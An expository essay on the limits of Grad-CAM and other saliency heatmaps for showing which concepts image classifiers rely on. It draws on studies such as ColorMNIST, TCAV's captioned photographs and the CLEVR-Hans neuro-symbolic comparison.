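
The reply is right, and it narrows the objection considerably. Heatmaps over well-chosen images can sometimes show which concept a model used, though a single heatmap cannot. Telling the models apart depends mostly on the choice of images. In this network the class score is the map's value divided by the number of positions, so a person could separate the models by comparing scores, without making heatmaps. A heatmap adds information when several objects share a photograph. If a red cube and a grey sphere are side by side, it shows which of them raised the score.

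Putting both objects in one photograph also preserves their relative values in the display. A program rescales each heatmap separately, so a value of 1.5 on a lone red cube looks the same as a value of 3. A model with weights of (0.9, 0.1) would then look the same as one with equal weights. In a shared photograph, that first model would give the sphere 2.7 and the cube 0.3, and the difference would be visible.

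The harder requirement is that somebody has to suspect that the network is using colour. A cube in a photograph also has a size, a material, a position and a shadow, and separating each of these from the shape takes more pictures. The collection that misled the network is the least likely to contain them. If every large cube in it is grey, for example, somebody has to make a picture of a large red one.

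### ColorMNIST, where colour and shape share the same pixels

Trained networks show the problem. ColorMNIST is a coloured version of MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. In the training images, each digit has its own colour, so all the nines, for example, are the same colour. In the test images, the pairing is shuffled or inverted. Stammer and colleagues report that a simple CNN reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only 23% on the test images, because it had learned mainly to recognise colours.

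In one example, a network classified a zero as a nine because the zero had the colour of the training nines. The Grad-CAM map marked the pixels of the digit. The map is correct, because the colour that misled the network was in those pixels. But a reader who had only the map would see that the marked strokes form a round shape, and would wrongly conclude that the network had used the shape and misread it, perhaps because of the handwriting.

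The evidence that the network used colour comes from the fall in accuracy when the colours changed and the match between this zero's colour and that of the training nines, rather than from the heatmap. Stammer and colleagues say that the reason for the error is unclear to anyone who doesn't know the training data. The map also can't show how much the network relied on colour. If the test colours were random, a network that used only colour would be right about 10% of the time, so an accuracy of 23% may mean that this network also used shape to some extent.

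A wrong inference about the concept also makes the network harder to repair. In explanatory interactive learning, a person checks a model's explanations during training and corrects them, for instance by marking regions the model should ignore. On ColorMNIST, that region would be the digit, but the useful correction is to ignore the colour, which can't be done by masking part of the image. Stammer and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to penalise the wrong explanations directly, which raised accuracy on the inverted test images to only 31%.

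This example shows that a network can rely on the wrong concept while its heatmap marks exactly the right object. It is one heatmap from a simple network on toy images, so it gives little evidence of how often heatmaps mislead people in practice.

### Confounders with a place of their own

Grad-CAM was much more useful in the doctor and nurse example. The biased network relied on faces and hair, which are in a different part of the picture from coats and stethoscopes, so the maps could show which of these it used.

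Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the biased and retrained networks' heatmaps for the same photographs. Both networks correctly classified one person as a nurse, but the biased network's map marked the face and the retrained network's map marked the short sleeves. The predictions alone would not have shown this difference. The biased network mistook the doctors in two other photographs for nurses, and its maps marked the face and hairstyle. The retrained network classified both correctly, and its maps marked the white coat and the stethoscope.

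Even here, the maps don't show which concept the network used. A face shows a person's age, expression and make-up as well as gender, and the evidence that the network used gender came from elsewhere. The same is true of the retrained network, whose maps Selvaraju and colleagues describe as marking the right regions. Short sleeves may be common among nurses in search results without being part of what "nurse" means. If so, the network had replaced one confounder with a less offensive one.

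In another of their examples, a network that answers questions about pictures had to give the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The Grad-CAM map for the answer "red" marked the lower part, the map for "yellow" marked the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. The maps separate the two colours because they are in different places on the hydrant. The maps can't show whether the network detected yellow or had learned that hydrant caps are often yellow.

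Most of the data sets that researchers have used to study confounders make the task easier for heatmaps, because the confounder can be separated from the relevant features in the image. This is true of four of the five earlier data sets that Stammer and colleagues list, including a collection of plant images and one of skin cancers. The exception is ColorMNIST. Stammer and colleagues built their own data set, CLEVR-Hans, partly to provide another in which the confounder cannot be separated this way.

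*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a recent example of the easier version. A network that had to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones learned to use a watermark, and heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, not Grad-CAM, clearly marked it. The study also describes a way to restrict such a map to one concept, such as "mouth" or "watermark", by following only the channels thought to encode it. Unlike an ordinary heatmap, the restricted map links the marked place to a concept, provided that the channels really do encode it.

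When a confounder has its own place in the image, a heatmap can highlight that place even if the confounder is absent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a network on images with an added marker and records where the hottest point of each heatmap falls. On marked test images, it fell on the marker in 100% of the Grad-CAM maps and 96% of the plain gradient maps. On clean images, it still fell on the empty spot in 92% of the Grad-CAM maps, compared with 56% of the plain gradient maps. The textbook takes this as a reason to trust Grad-CAM more as a detector of shortcuts. A hot spot over nothing may prompt someone to ask what used to be there. But the wafer networks also produced heat in a fixed corner without any marker, so the spot is evidence of a shortcut only if a network trained without the marker doesn't produce it.

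*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training pictures, and then often classified sheep without the patch as cows. The Grad-CAM map for one of these mistakes marked mainly the sheep. The missing patch caused the mistake, but a reader of the map would suppose that something about the animal had looked like a cow. The researchers found the patch by identifying the training picture with the most influence on the mistake and computing which of its pixels were responsible.

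### What people conclude from heatmaps

Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well people read the pictures their method produces. They chose photographs that contained exactly two labelled kinds of object, made a picture of the evidence for one kind, and asked 43 crowdworkers which kind it depicted. The study covered 90 pairs of photograph and class, with nine answers for each picture. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Adding Grad-CAM to deconvolution, a method similar to guided backpropagation, raised the figure from 53.33% to 61.23%. If the workers had only two answers to choose from, guessing would have given about 50%.

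Workers in the study had to say which object the picture shows. A worker who sees a sharp outline of a dog and no cat can do this without knowing whether the network used the ears, the fur or the colour. The study is therefore good evidence that Grad-CAM adds information about the class, but it provides no evidence about which concepts the network used within the marked region.

In the companion study, crowdworkers who saw Guided Grad-CAM images rated VGG-16 as more reliable than AlexNet by an average of 1.27. With guided backpropagation alone, the average was 1.00, so most of the preference did not depend on Grad-CAM. Neither study showed anyone a plain Grad-CAM heatmap, which is blurrier and has no outlines or textures to recognise.

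More recent studies have used plain Grad-CAM maps, but they mostly test which maps people prefer. In *AIM* (2025), 107 people each made 25 choices between two Grad-CAM maps of the same image. One map came from a standard CNN and the other from a version with an added masking method meant to make the network rely on genuine features. People clearly preferred the maps from the modified network. This suggests that its maps match what people expect a classifier to use, but the participants could not tell what either network actually used.

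*SACX* (2026) reports a study in which 45 people compared two heatmaps for each of 20 images. One was a Grad-CAM map for a class that the network had not predicted, and the other came from the paper's own method. Participants chose the map that better showed where the image lacked features of that class. On average, they preferred the paper's method in 63.9% of trials (95% confidence interval 56.1% to 71.7%). This task suits the paper's method because Grad-CAM marks evidence that is present. Participants also had to judge only where features were missing, which they could do without knowing what those features were.

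Doctors' judgements have a similar limit. *PulmoX-Net* reports a clinical review of 100 Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays that the network had classified correctly. In 95% of the maps, the marked region at least partly matched where the clinicians expected the abnormality, and the average plausibility rating was 4.39 out of 5. The clinicians saw signs that the network attended to artefacts in 9% of the maps. The review checks for confounders outside the lungs, but a network that relied on the overall brightness of the lungs, for example, would also have passed it.

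Other recent studies did not test Grad-CAM in a way that bears on the question. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people from 21 countries each saw heatmaps for 31 images. Each person saw maps from one standard attribution method, with or without the paper's correction, and had to say which class the model was focusing on. As in the study by Selvaraju and colleagues, a correct answer identifies an object, not a property of it.

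The 65 graduate students in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) rated whether a heatmap gave "sufficient information to understand the model's decision". This rating is closer to the question of concepts, but it measures whether people feel they understand. The study used only plain gradient maps, not Grad-CAM. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) put heatmaps next to explanations that named the features of a bird. In one version, a dot appeared on the photograph when the user pointed at a concept in the list. This shows the user which place goes with which concept, whereas heatmap readers have to work that out themselves. But the researchers made mock-ups to control the presentation, so the study is about how people use explanations, not whether any method produces correct ones.

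A stricter approach is to ask people to predict how the network will classify new pictures. Someone who believes that it uses shape when it uses colour should make wrong predictions. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that people did somewhat better when the example images came with heatmaps, but were still right only 60.7% of the time. The heatmaps led them to notice the marked features. The study didn't establish whether this also drew their attention away from properties that heatmaps don't usually mark, which would be a problem if the network relied on one of those. It made its maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, so the 60.7% figure isn't direct evidence about Grad-CAM.

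*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger experiment of this kind, with 1,150 participants. One of its tasks used a network trained on a biased set of husky and wolf pictures. One control group saw no explanation, and another saw a map of what stands out in the picture, computed without the network. The second control is useful because any coloured overlay might make people look at the photographs more carefully.

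### TCAV and the captioned photographs

A researcher can also test a named concept directly. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced a method for this, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. The network processes both sets, and a simple linear classifier learns to tell them apart by their activations in one layer. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector $v_C$. For a photograph $x$ of a zebra, TCAV then measures how the class score changes if the activations move slightly in that direction:

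$$S_C(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v_C$$

$f(x)$ stands for the activations and $h$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into the class score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which $S_C$ is positive. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures and discard concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

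In the example of the grey cube, TCAV can distinguish the models that share a heatmap. Without the constant factor from averaging, the gradient is the pair of weights. If the vector for grey is (1, 0), then $S_{\text{grey}}$ is 1 for the model that uses colour, 0 for the model that uses shape and 0.5 for the model that uses both. But this result depends on good example pictures. If all the grey objects in the examples are cubes, the vector points equally towards both channels, at about (0.71, 0.71), and $S_{\text{grey}}$ is 0.71 for all three models, so TCAV can't distinguish them.

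Kim and colleagues compared TCAV with heatmaps in an experiment where they knew roughly what the networks used. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each. They trained four networks on versions of these photographs with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, every photograph of a cab carried the word "cab". With 30% noise, a random word replaced the right one in 30% of the photographs. A network could learn to use the object, the caption or both. The researchers then tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been using the object.

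All four networks relied more on the object than on the caption for cabs, but for cucumbers their relative reliance on the two depended on how noisy the captions were. TCAV scores for the two concepts followed the same pattern, with the object's score rising as the captions became less reliable.

Next, 50 crowdworkers judged heatmaps from two of the networks, the ones with no noise and 100% noise. The heatmaps came from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the photograph. For each class and method, a worker looked at four photographs with their heatmaps and rated the importance of the object and of the caption from 1 to 10. Workers gave the correct one the higher rating only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often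 when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

This result is worse for heatmaps than it may appear, because the caption and the object were in separate places in the photograph. The workers could hardly judge which of the two places mattered more, even though they didn't have to infer a concept from a place. But Kim and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, so their experiment can't show whether its smoother maps would have been easier to read or its coarse grid would have blurred the caption into the object.

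The comparison with TCAV is also uneven. Crowdworkers judged the heatmaps by eye, while the researchers themselves compared the TCAV scores with the networks' accuracy. The researchers also supplied the two concepts, and they knew about the captions because they had put them in the photographs. A user who did not suspect the captions would not have tested for them.

### When nobody knows the confounder

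Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this more realistic situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

The researchers built such networks by adding one of three signals to the training pictures of one chosen class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then checked whether the networks had learned a signal by adding it to pictures of other classes. They counted a network as faulty if this changed the prediction to the chosen class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time for all three signals. Most studies of heatmaps lack such independent evidence of what the networks used.

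The researchers tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. They used SSIM, the similarity measure from the randomisation tests, to compare each map with an ideal one that marked only the signal. On X-rays of hands with a tag, the faulty network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so they did mark the tag. But the sound network's maps for the same X-rays scored between 0.46 and 0.61, although the tag hardly affected its predictions. A person who saw those maps would have wrongly concluded that the sound network relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

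To simulate the engineer's situation, the researchers also compared the faulty and the sound network on pictures without the signal. If the two sets of maps look alike, nothing in them would alert her. For the tag, the similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 with three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. The evidence for this is less clear than they suggest, since by their own rule of thumb a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. But noisy maps get low scores for reasons unrelated to the signal, so a low similarity doesn't mean a person would notice anything useful.

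TCAV did better when the researchers knew what to look for. It detected the tag and the stripes when tested for those features, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it also missed the blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as particular bones of the hand, the results for the faulty and the sound network were statistically indistinguishable.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some received a warning about possible confounders. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that most influenced the prediction, or the predictions alone. The table gives the median answers.

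| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad heatmaps helped somewhat, because people who saw them rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one. But their median rating of the faulty model was 3, the middle of the scale, with or without the warning.

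If the confounder is visible in the image, Adebayo and colleagues advise making heatmaps for pictures that contain the suspected signal, using the class associated with that signal. This is the same remedy as with the red cube and the grey sphere, and it also requires someone to suspect a particular signal beforehand.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be effective even for unknown confounders. It compares explanations of networks that learned a confounder with explanations of networks that did not. This is a reasonable way to evaluate explanation methods, but the engineer with the knee X-rays has only one network and no sound one to compare it with. Even if she had both and their heatmaps differed, she would still have to work out which property of the marked region caused the difference.

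## The CLEVR-Hans comparison with a neuro-symbolic classifier

If a classifier works from named properties, its explanations can use the same names. Stammer and colleagues built a neuro-symbolic classifier of this kind and compared it with a CNN explained with Grad-CAM. They tested both on CLEVR-Hans, where the main confounders are the colour or material of an object that the class rule also mentions, so a heatmap cannot separate the confounder from the object's other properties by location.

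### The scenes and their confounders

CLEVR-Hans consists of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Stammer and colleagues made them with the program behind CLEVR, an older data set for testing visual reasoning. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes, each with 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test scenes.

| Class | Rule | Training and validation scenes | Test scenes |
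|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey | The large cube can be any colour |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | The small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | No confounder | No confounder |

The scenes also contain other objects, which can match part of another class's rule but never all of it. For example, a class 3 scene may contain a large grey cube, but not together with a large cylinder. Grey alone is therefore a poor guide to class 1, and the easy mistake is to learn a rule that is too narrow, such as "a large grey cube and a large cylinder". That rule fits every training and validation scene, so a network that learns it can classify every validation scene correctly and still misclassify a class 1 scene whose large cube is red. A large drop in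 accuracy from the validation set to the test set is evidence that the network relies on a confounder, and this evidence doesn't depend on any explanation method.

CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them confounded. It includes the three classes above and adds rules about number and position, such as three spheres in the left half of the picture. In one of the new classes, a small cyan object stands in front of two red ones. The cyan object is always a cube in training but can have any shape in the test set.

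### A CNN and a table of objects

The CNN was a ResNet-34. Stammer and colleagues removed its last six convolutional layers because the final grid was too coarse for a useful heatmap. For their 128 by 128 pixel scenes, this should give Grad-CAM an 8 by 8 grid instead of a 4 by 4 one. ResNets normally average their last feature maps before a single linear layer. If the shortened network still does this, Grad-CAM is exact on that grid, and any doubt about which concept the CNN used comes from the limits of heatmaps in general.

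The neuro-symbolic classifier first turns the scene into a table with one row per object. It does this with Slot Attention, a module that sits on top of a small CNN and has ten "slots", each a list of numbers that should come to describe one object. The slots compete for the positions of the CNN's grid. If $u_p$ is the list of numbers for position $p$ and $q_m$ is the one for slot $m$, both of length $D$, the share of position $p$ that goes to slot $m$ is

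$$B_{pm} = \frac{e^{\,u_p \cdot q_m/\sqrt{D}}}{\sum_{n} e^{\,u_p \cdot q_n/\sqrt{D}}}$$

The slots' shares at each position add up to 1, so a slot that matches a position well leaves only a small share for the others. The module updates each slot from the positions where its share is large, then repeats the competition, for three rounds in total. Finally, it predicts the shape, size, colour, material and position of the object in each slot. For shape, size and colour, Stammer and colleagues set the most likely value to 1 and the others to 0.

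A second network, a Set Transformer, takes the human-readable table as input and predicts the class. It uses attention to relate the rows to one another, and their order doesn't affect its prediction. This network is the reasoning part of the system, but it contains no written rules and learns from examples.

To explain a prediction, the researchers apply integrated gradients to the table. For an entry $z_j$ and a class output $g$, with a table of zeros as the starting point, the importance is

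$$\mathrm{IG}_j(z) = z_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g(\alpha z)}{\partial z_j}\, d\alpha$$

They keep only the positive values. The system can also produce its own heatmap by adding up the attention shares $B$ of every slot whose importance passes a threshold. This heatmap shows which objects mattered, and the table shows which of their attributes did.

### One scene and two explanations

Stammer and colleagues introduce the problem with a class 1 scene. The CNN's heatmap is hottest over the large grey cube but, as with the coloured digits in ColorMNIST, it doesn't show whether the colour affected the classification.

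In a simplified version of the scene, the neuro-symbolic system's table might look like this:

| Object | Size | Shape | Colour | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | cube | grey | rubber |
| 2 | large | cylinder | red | metal |
| 3 | small | sphere | blue | metal |

A model that has learned the true rule should give high importance to "large" and "cube" in the first row and to "large" and "cylinder" in the second. If "grey" also has a high value, even a reader who knows nothing about the training data can see that the model relies on colour. The researchers' printed explanations for their uncorrected model include confounding attributes.

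They also show a test scene that every version of both systems classified correctly. The heatmap left it unclear whether the CNN had used both relevant objects. The table explaining the uncorrected neuro-symbolic model's decision was clearer on this point, and it showed that the model had reached the correct answer for a partly wrong reason. The model picked out the right objects and attributes only after correction.

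### Accuracy before and after correction

Both systems relied on the confounders. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over five training runs, before and after the researchers corrected the explanations.

| Model | Hans3 validation | Hans3 test | Hans7 validation | Hans7 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.55 | 70.34 | 96.09 | 84.50 |
| CNN, heatmaps corrected | 99.69 | 70.77 | 96.08 | 89.26 |
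| Neuro-symbolic | 98.55 | 81.71 | 96.88 | 90.97 |
| Neuro-symbolic, table explanations corrected | 100.00 | 91.31 | 98.76 | 94.96 |

The CNN's 70.34% is almost exactly what the too-narrow rule predicts. CLEVR has eight colours, so about one in eight large cubes in the class 1 test scenes should still be grey. A network that recognised only those scenes, and got classes 2 and 3 entirely right, would have an accuracy of

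$$\frac{1/8 + 1 + 1}{3} \approx 70.8\%$$

The researchers' breakdown by class supports the same conclusion. The CNN had most of its trouble with the grey cubes of class 1 and hardly any with the metal spheres of class 2.

To correct the explanations through explanatory interactive learning, the researchers add a penalty to the ordinary classification error $L_{\text{class}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert a_i - e_i \rVert^2$$

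Here $e_i$ is the model's explanation for scene $i$, $a_i$ is the explanation a user would want, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the CNN, $a_i$ was a mask over the objects in the class rule, shrunk to the size of the Grad-CAM grid. For the neuro-symbolic model, $a_i$ was a table with a 1 at each attribute in the rule. The researchers simulated a user who knew the true rules and gave fully correct feedback.

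After correction, the CNN's heatmaps on CLEVR-Hans3 clearly marked the relevant objects, but its test accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. A reviewer who judged the CNN by its new heatmaps would have approved a network that still failed on most cubes of the wrong colour. This is the paper's strongest result on what a heatmap can and can't reveal, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with the neuro-symbolic classifier.

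Correcting the table explanations raised the neuro-symbolic model's test accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Much of the remaining error seems to have come from mistakes in the table, because the reasoning network reached near-perfect test accuracy when the researchers gave it the true attributes of every object.

Heatmap correction did help on CLEVR-Hans7, so the claim that visual correction fails holds for only one of the two data sets. It raised the CNN's test accuracy by 4.8 points, slightly more than the 4.0 points that the neuro-symbolic model gained from its own correction, and brought the CNN within two points of the uncorrected neuro-symbolic model. Correction may have helped because some of the CNN's mistakes on this data set came from relying on the wrong objects, which a mask can fix. The confounders also seem to have been weaker. Both systems did better on the three shared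 classes than they had on CLEVR-Hans3, and Stammer and colleagues suggest that the four extra classes supplied more scenes outside class 1 that contained a large grey cube.

### A single rule against grey

The corrections above required feedback on every training scene. With named attributes, a user can instead state one rule for the whole data set, such as "never use grey". Stammer and colleagues implement this by penalising the sensitivity of the predictions to the grey entries of the table:

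$$\lambda \sum_i \sum_{d\,\in\,\text{grey}} \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial z_{id}} \sum_c \log p_i^c \right)^2$$

where $p_i^c$ is the probability of class $c$ for scene $i$. If changing a grey entry slightly doesn't change any probability, the penalty is zero.

The rule raised accuracy on class 1 from 52.98% to 83.50%. As with ColorMNIST, no mask on a heatmap could express this correction. This is the best argument for the neuro-symbolic system, because its explanation named the confounder, and that was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy.

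Accuracy over all three classes rose much less, from 81.71% to 83.26%. The researchers call this a minor advantage, but the two pairs of figures imply a considerable loss elsewhere. The classes are the same size, so the average accuracy on classes 2 and 3 must have been

$$\frac{3 \times 81.71 - 52.98}{2} \approx 96.1\% \quad \text{before, and} \quad \frac{3 \times 83.26 - 83.50}{2} \approx 83.1\% \quad \text{after.}$$

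The rule therefore raised the score on one class by about 30 points and lowered it on the others by about 13 points on average. Perhaps the model without grey classified too many scenes as class 1. The results also varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.46 points for the overall figure. Even a simple, true rule can have side effects in a trained network, so somebody has to check for them.

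### Two classifiers with different training

The heatmap and the table explain different classifiers. The Grad-CAM heatmap belongs to a CNN with a test accuracy of 70%, and the table belongs to a neuro-symbolic model with a test accuracy of 82%. Nobody can produce the same kind of table for the CNN, because it has no entries for "grey" or "cube". The table also can't show whether the CNN uses colour, since one model might use colour when the other doesn't. TCAV tests a named concept against a network's activations, so it would at least have tested the CNN itself for grey.

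The neuro-symbolic system allows one comparison within a single model, since it can show an attention map next to the table for the same prediction. The table lists attributes of an object that the map only marks. But the attention map shows where a slot got its information and is not a Grad-CAM map.

The two systems also learned from different data. Stammer and colleagues trained the Slot Attention module on the original CLEVR scenes, with labels for every object's attributes, before applying it to CLEVR-Hans. Large cubes come in every colour in those scenes, so the module had already learned to treat colour and shape as separate properties. The CNN had no attribute labels and had to learn from confounded scenes which properties existed. The neuro-symbolic classifier's 11-point lead on the CLEVR-Hans3 test set before any correction may come more from this training than from its use of symbols.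 *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) similarly attributes the high accuracy of NEUMANN, another system that does well on CLEVR-Hans, to Slot Attention trained on CLEVR and to carefully designed background knowledge.

The feedback was also unequal. The CNN received a mask marking which objects mattered, while the other model received a corrected table identifying which attributes of those objects mattered, which is almost the class rule itself. The researchers would answer that this is their point, because a heatmap can't show which attributes matter. That is fair as a claim about heatmaps, but it doesn't show that a CNN can't learn the same lesson by other means, for example from a few scenes with recoloured cubes. The researchers consider such counterexamples inconvenient, but they did not test them on CLEVR-Hans.

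The symbolic explanation is a gradient attribution, like many heatmaps, but applied to a table instead of an image, so it isn't a readout of the model's reasoning either. Like the gradients of the two boat classifiers, it doesn't show how the attributes combine. For a grey cube, integrated gradients gives "cube" and "grey" an importance of one half each whether the model multiplies the two entries or averages them, so a reader could not tell whether grey was required or only helpful. The calculation also uses tables that describe objects as, say, 40% cube and 40% grey, which the network was not trained on.

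The researchers scored each explanation by adding up its differences from the true class rule. After correction, the average error fell from 4.99 to 1.37 on CLEVR-Hans3 and from 7.26 to 3.35 on CLEVR-Hans7, where two classes whose rules involve counting improved least. This measures whether the model gives the right reasons, assuming its explanations are faithful. It can't test that assumption, and the training had pushed the explanations towards the same rules. The rise in test accuracy is better evidence that the model itself had changed.

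The claim that people find the table clearer than the heatmap rests on printed examples. These convince a reader who knows the class rules, but no study tested whether people who don't know the rules would identify grey from the table or miss it in the heatmap.

### CLEVR-Hans in 2025 and 2026

In *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025) retrained the neuro-symbolic model and reproduced its main weakness. It scored 98.86% on the CLEVR-Hans3 validation set but 82.43% on the test set, close to the original figures. A readable table of attributes does not by itself prevent a model from learning a confounder.

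Their own system replaces the Set Transformer with a form of argumentation based on past cases. It assigns the default class unless a stored scene with more specific features counts against it, and a still more specific scene can overrule that objection. A reader can follow each step. Its accuracy was 75.59% on the validation set and 75.13% on the test set, so it barely fell when the confounders were removed. de Olim Gaul and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the system learned more general rules, which is plausible, but the older model was still more accurate on both sets.

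They also conclude that purely neural models cannot do well on the task, but the evidence for this is poor. Their ResNet-18 reached only 59.02% on the validation set, compared with 99.55% for the 2021 CNN, so it had failed to learn even the confounded version of the task. They also gave the table from Slot Attention to a plain three-layer network, which reached 52.97% on the test set. A plain network's output depends on the order of the rows, and Slot Attention fills them in no fixed order. This probably explains why the network scored so low even though the table contained the right concepts.

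Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CLEVR-Hans3 without confounders and got 97.87%. Their own system, NCV, is trained as a game between three networks. One selects twelve concepts to help the classification, a second selects concepts to mislead it, and a third, the verifier, predicts the class from the selected concepts alone. After training, only the helpful selection is used. The explanation is the list of concepts the verifier received, so the verifier cannot have used any others, though the list doesn't show how it combined them.

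Turan and colleagues took the concepts from a module trained on CLEVR, which they describe as an unsupervised module. They compared NCV with two concept bottleneck models that used the same concepts, one with a linear classifier and one with a nonlinear one. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on unconfounded CLEVR-Hans3 test scenes for different shares of unconfounded training data.

| Unconfounded share | Linear bottleneck | Nonlinear bottleneck | NCV |
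|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.54 | 95.04 | 94.21 |
| 1% | 91.03 | 94.84 | 97.11 |
| 5% | 93.34 | 96.13 | 98.88 |
| 20% | 93.46 | 98.09 | 98.82 |

With fully confounded training data, all three models did about as well as the corrected neuro-symbolic model of 2021 or better, although nobody had corrected their explanations. Attribute labels are therefore not essential to resisting the confounders. Training on the original CLEVR scenes might be essential, since these models also had that advantage and the test included no CNN. According to the paper's text, NCV had the highest accuracy at 0%, but the nonlinear bottleneck was slightly ahead on CLEVR-Hans3. Adding 105 unconfounded scenes, the 1% in the table, raised NCV's accuracy by almost three points. Where such scenes are available, using them is an easier alternative to correcting explanations.

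Turan and colleagues also compare concepts with marked pixels by playing the same game on images, with one network selecting pixels instead of concepts. The resulting masks were broad and often covered whole objects or irrelevant background. This comparison is better matched than the one between Grad-CAM and a table because both explanations come from the same kind of training, but the paper again relies on examples. In one example, NCV's concepts were a small cube and a small metal sphere, which the paper presents as the class rule. In the rule of Stammer and colleagues, however, the cube must be metal, and a metal sphere is the confounder. This may be only a slip in the text, but it suggests that errors can go unnoticed even when concepts are named and easy to read.

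### Architectural parts and rules for bees

For photographs, people who know the subject have to supply the concepts. Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2021), in *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*, classify 1,092 pictures of historical façades as Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance or Baroque. They object that heatmaps are hard to measure, to correct and to convey to people without technical training. Their system first detects 14 kinds of architectural element, such as horseshoe arches and broken pediments, and adds up the detector's confidence for each kind. A small network then predicts the style from those 14 totals.

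The explanation consists of SHAP values, which estimate the Shapley value of each element for each style. Art historians had drawn a graph of which elements are typical of which style, so the researchers could check the values against it. A flat arch, for example, sometimes counted in favour of Renaissance, although the graph links it only to the Hispanic-Muslim style. The researchers' training method penalises such conflicts because they may come from mistaken detections. If a flat arch on a Renaissance façade has a SHAP value of 0.3, the simpler version multiplies the detector's error for that arch by 1.3.

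Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues report that accuracy improved by 3.6% over an earlier model and that a measure of disagreement with the graph fell from 0.93 to 0.55. The drop means that the model's reasons came closer to the experts', which is evidence that those reasons are plausible but not that they are faithful.

Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, start from the same complaint about heatmaps as the CLEVR-Hans paper. Their system, FLUENT, explains an existing classifier with rules that experts have written. A green metallic sweat bee, for instance, has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, and has neither a fuzzy body nor dense hair on its hind legs. Separate predictors, trained on the features of the same underlying network, estimate whether each concept is present. FLUENT then selects the rule that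 best fits the predicted class and the predicted concepts, given how often each predictor is wrong:

$$w(r) = \Pr(\hat\ell \mid \ell_r) \sum_{c \text{ satisfying } r} \; \prod_{i \in r} \Pr(\hat c_i \mid c_i)\,\Pr(c_i)$$

Here $\ell_r$ is the class that rule $r$ belongs to, $c_i$ is the true state of a concept in the rule, and hats mark predictions.

For example, suppose that class A requires a green head, class B requires a head that isn't green, and half of all bees have green heads. The classifier predicts A, which it does for 90% of true As and 20% of true Bs. The concept predictor finds no green, which happens for 5% of green heads and 95% of the others. The scores are $0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.0225$ for A's rule and $0.2 \times 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.095$ for B's. FLUENT would therefore explain the prediction of A with B's rule, at 81% confidence.

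In the experiments, the selected rule often disagreed with the classifier's prediction. With ConvNeXt V2-L, a modern CNN, the classifier labeled 99.7% of the bee photographs correctly, but the selected rule belonged to the right class in only 85.8%, so the rule contradicted a correct prediction in at least 13.9% of the photographs. On a synthetic data set, a weak classifier built on ResNet-50 was right 39.0% of the time, while the selected rule pointed to the right class 85.3% of the time. The rule therefore supported the correct class when the classifier had predicted a different one for at least 46.3% of the images.

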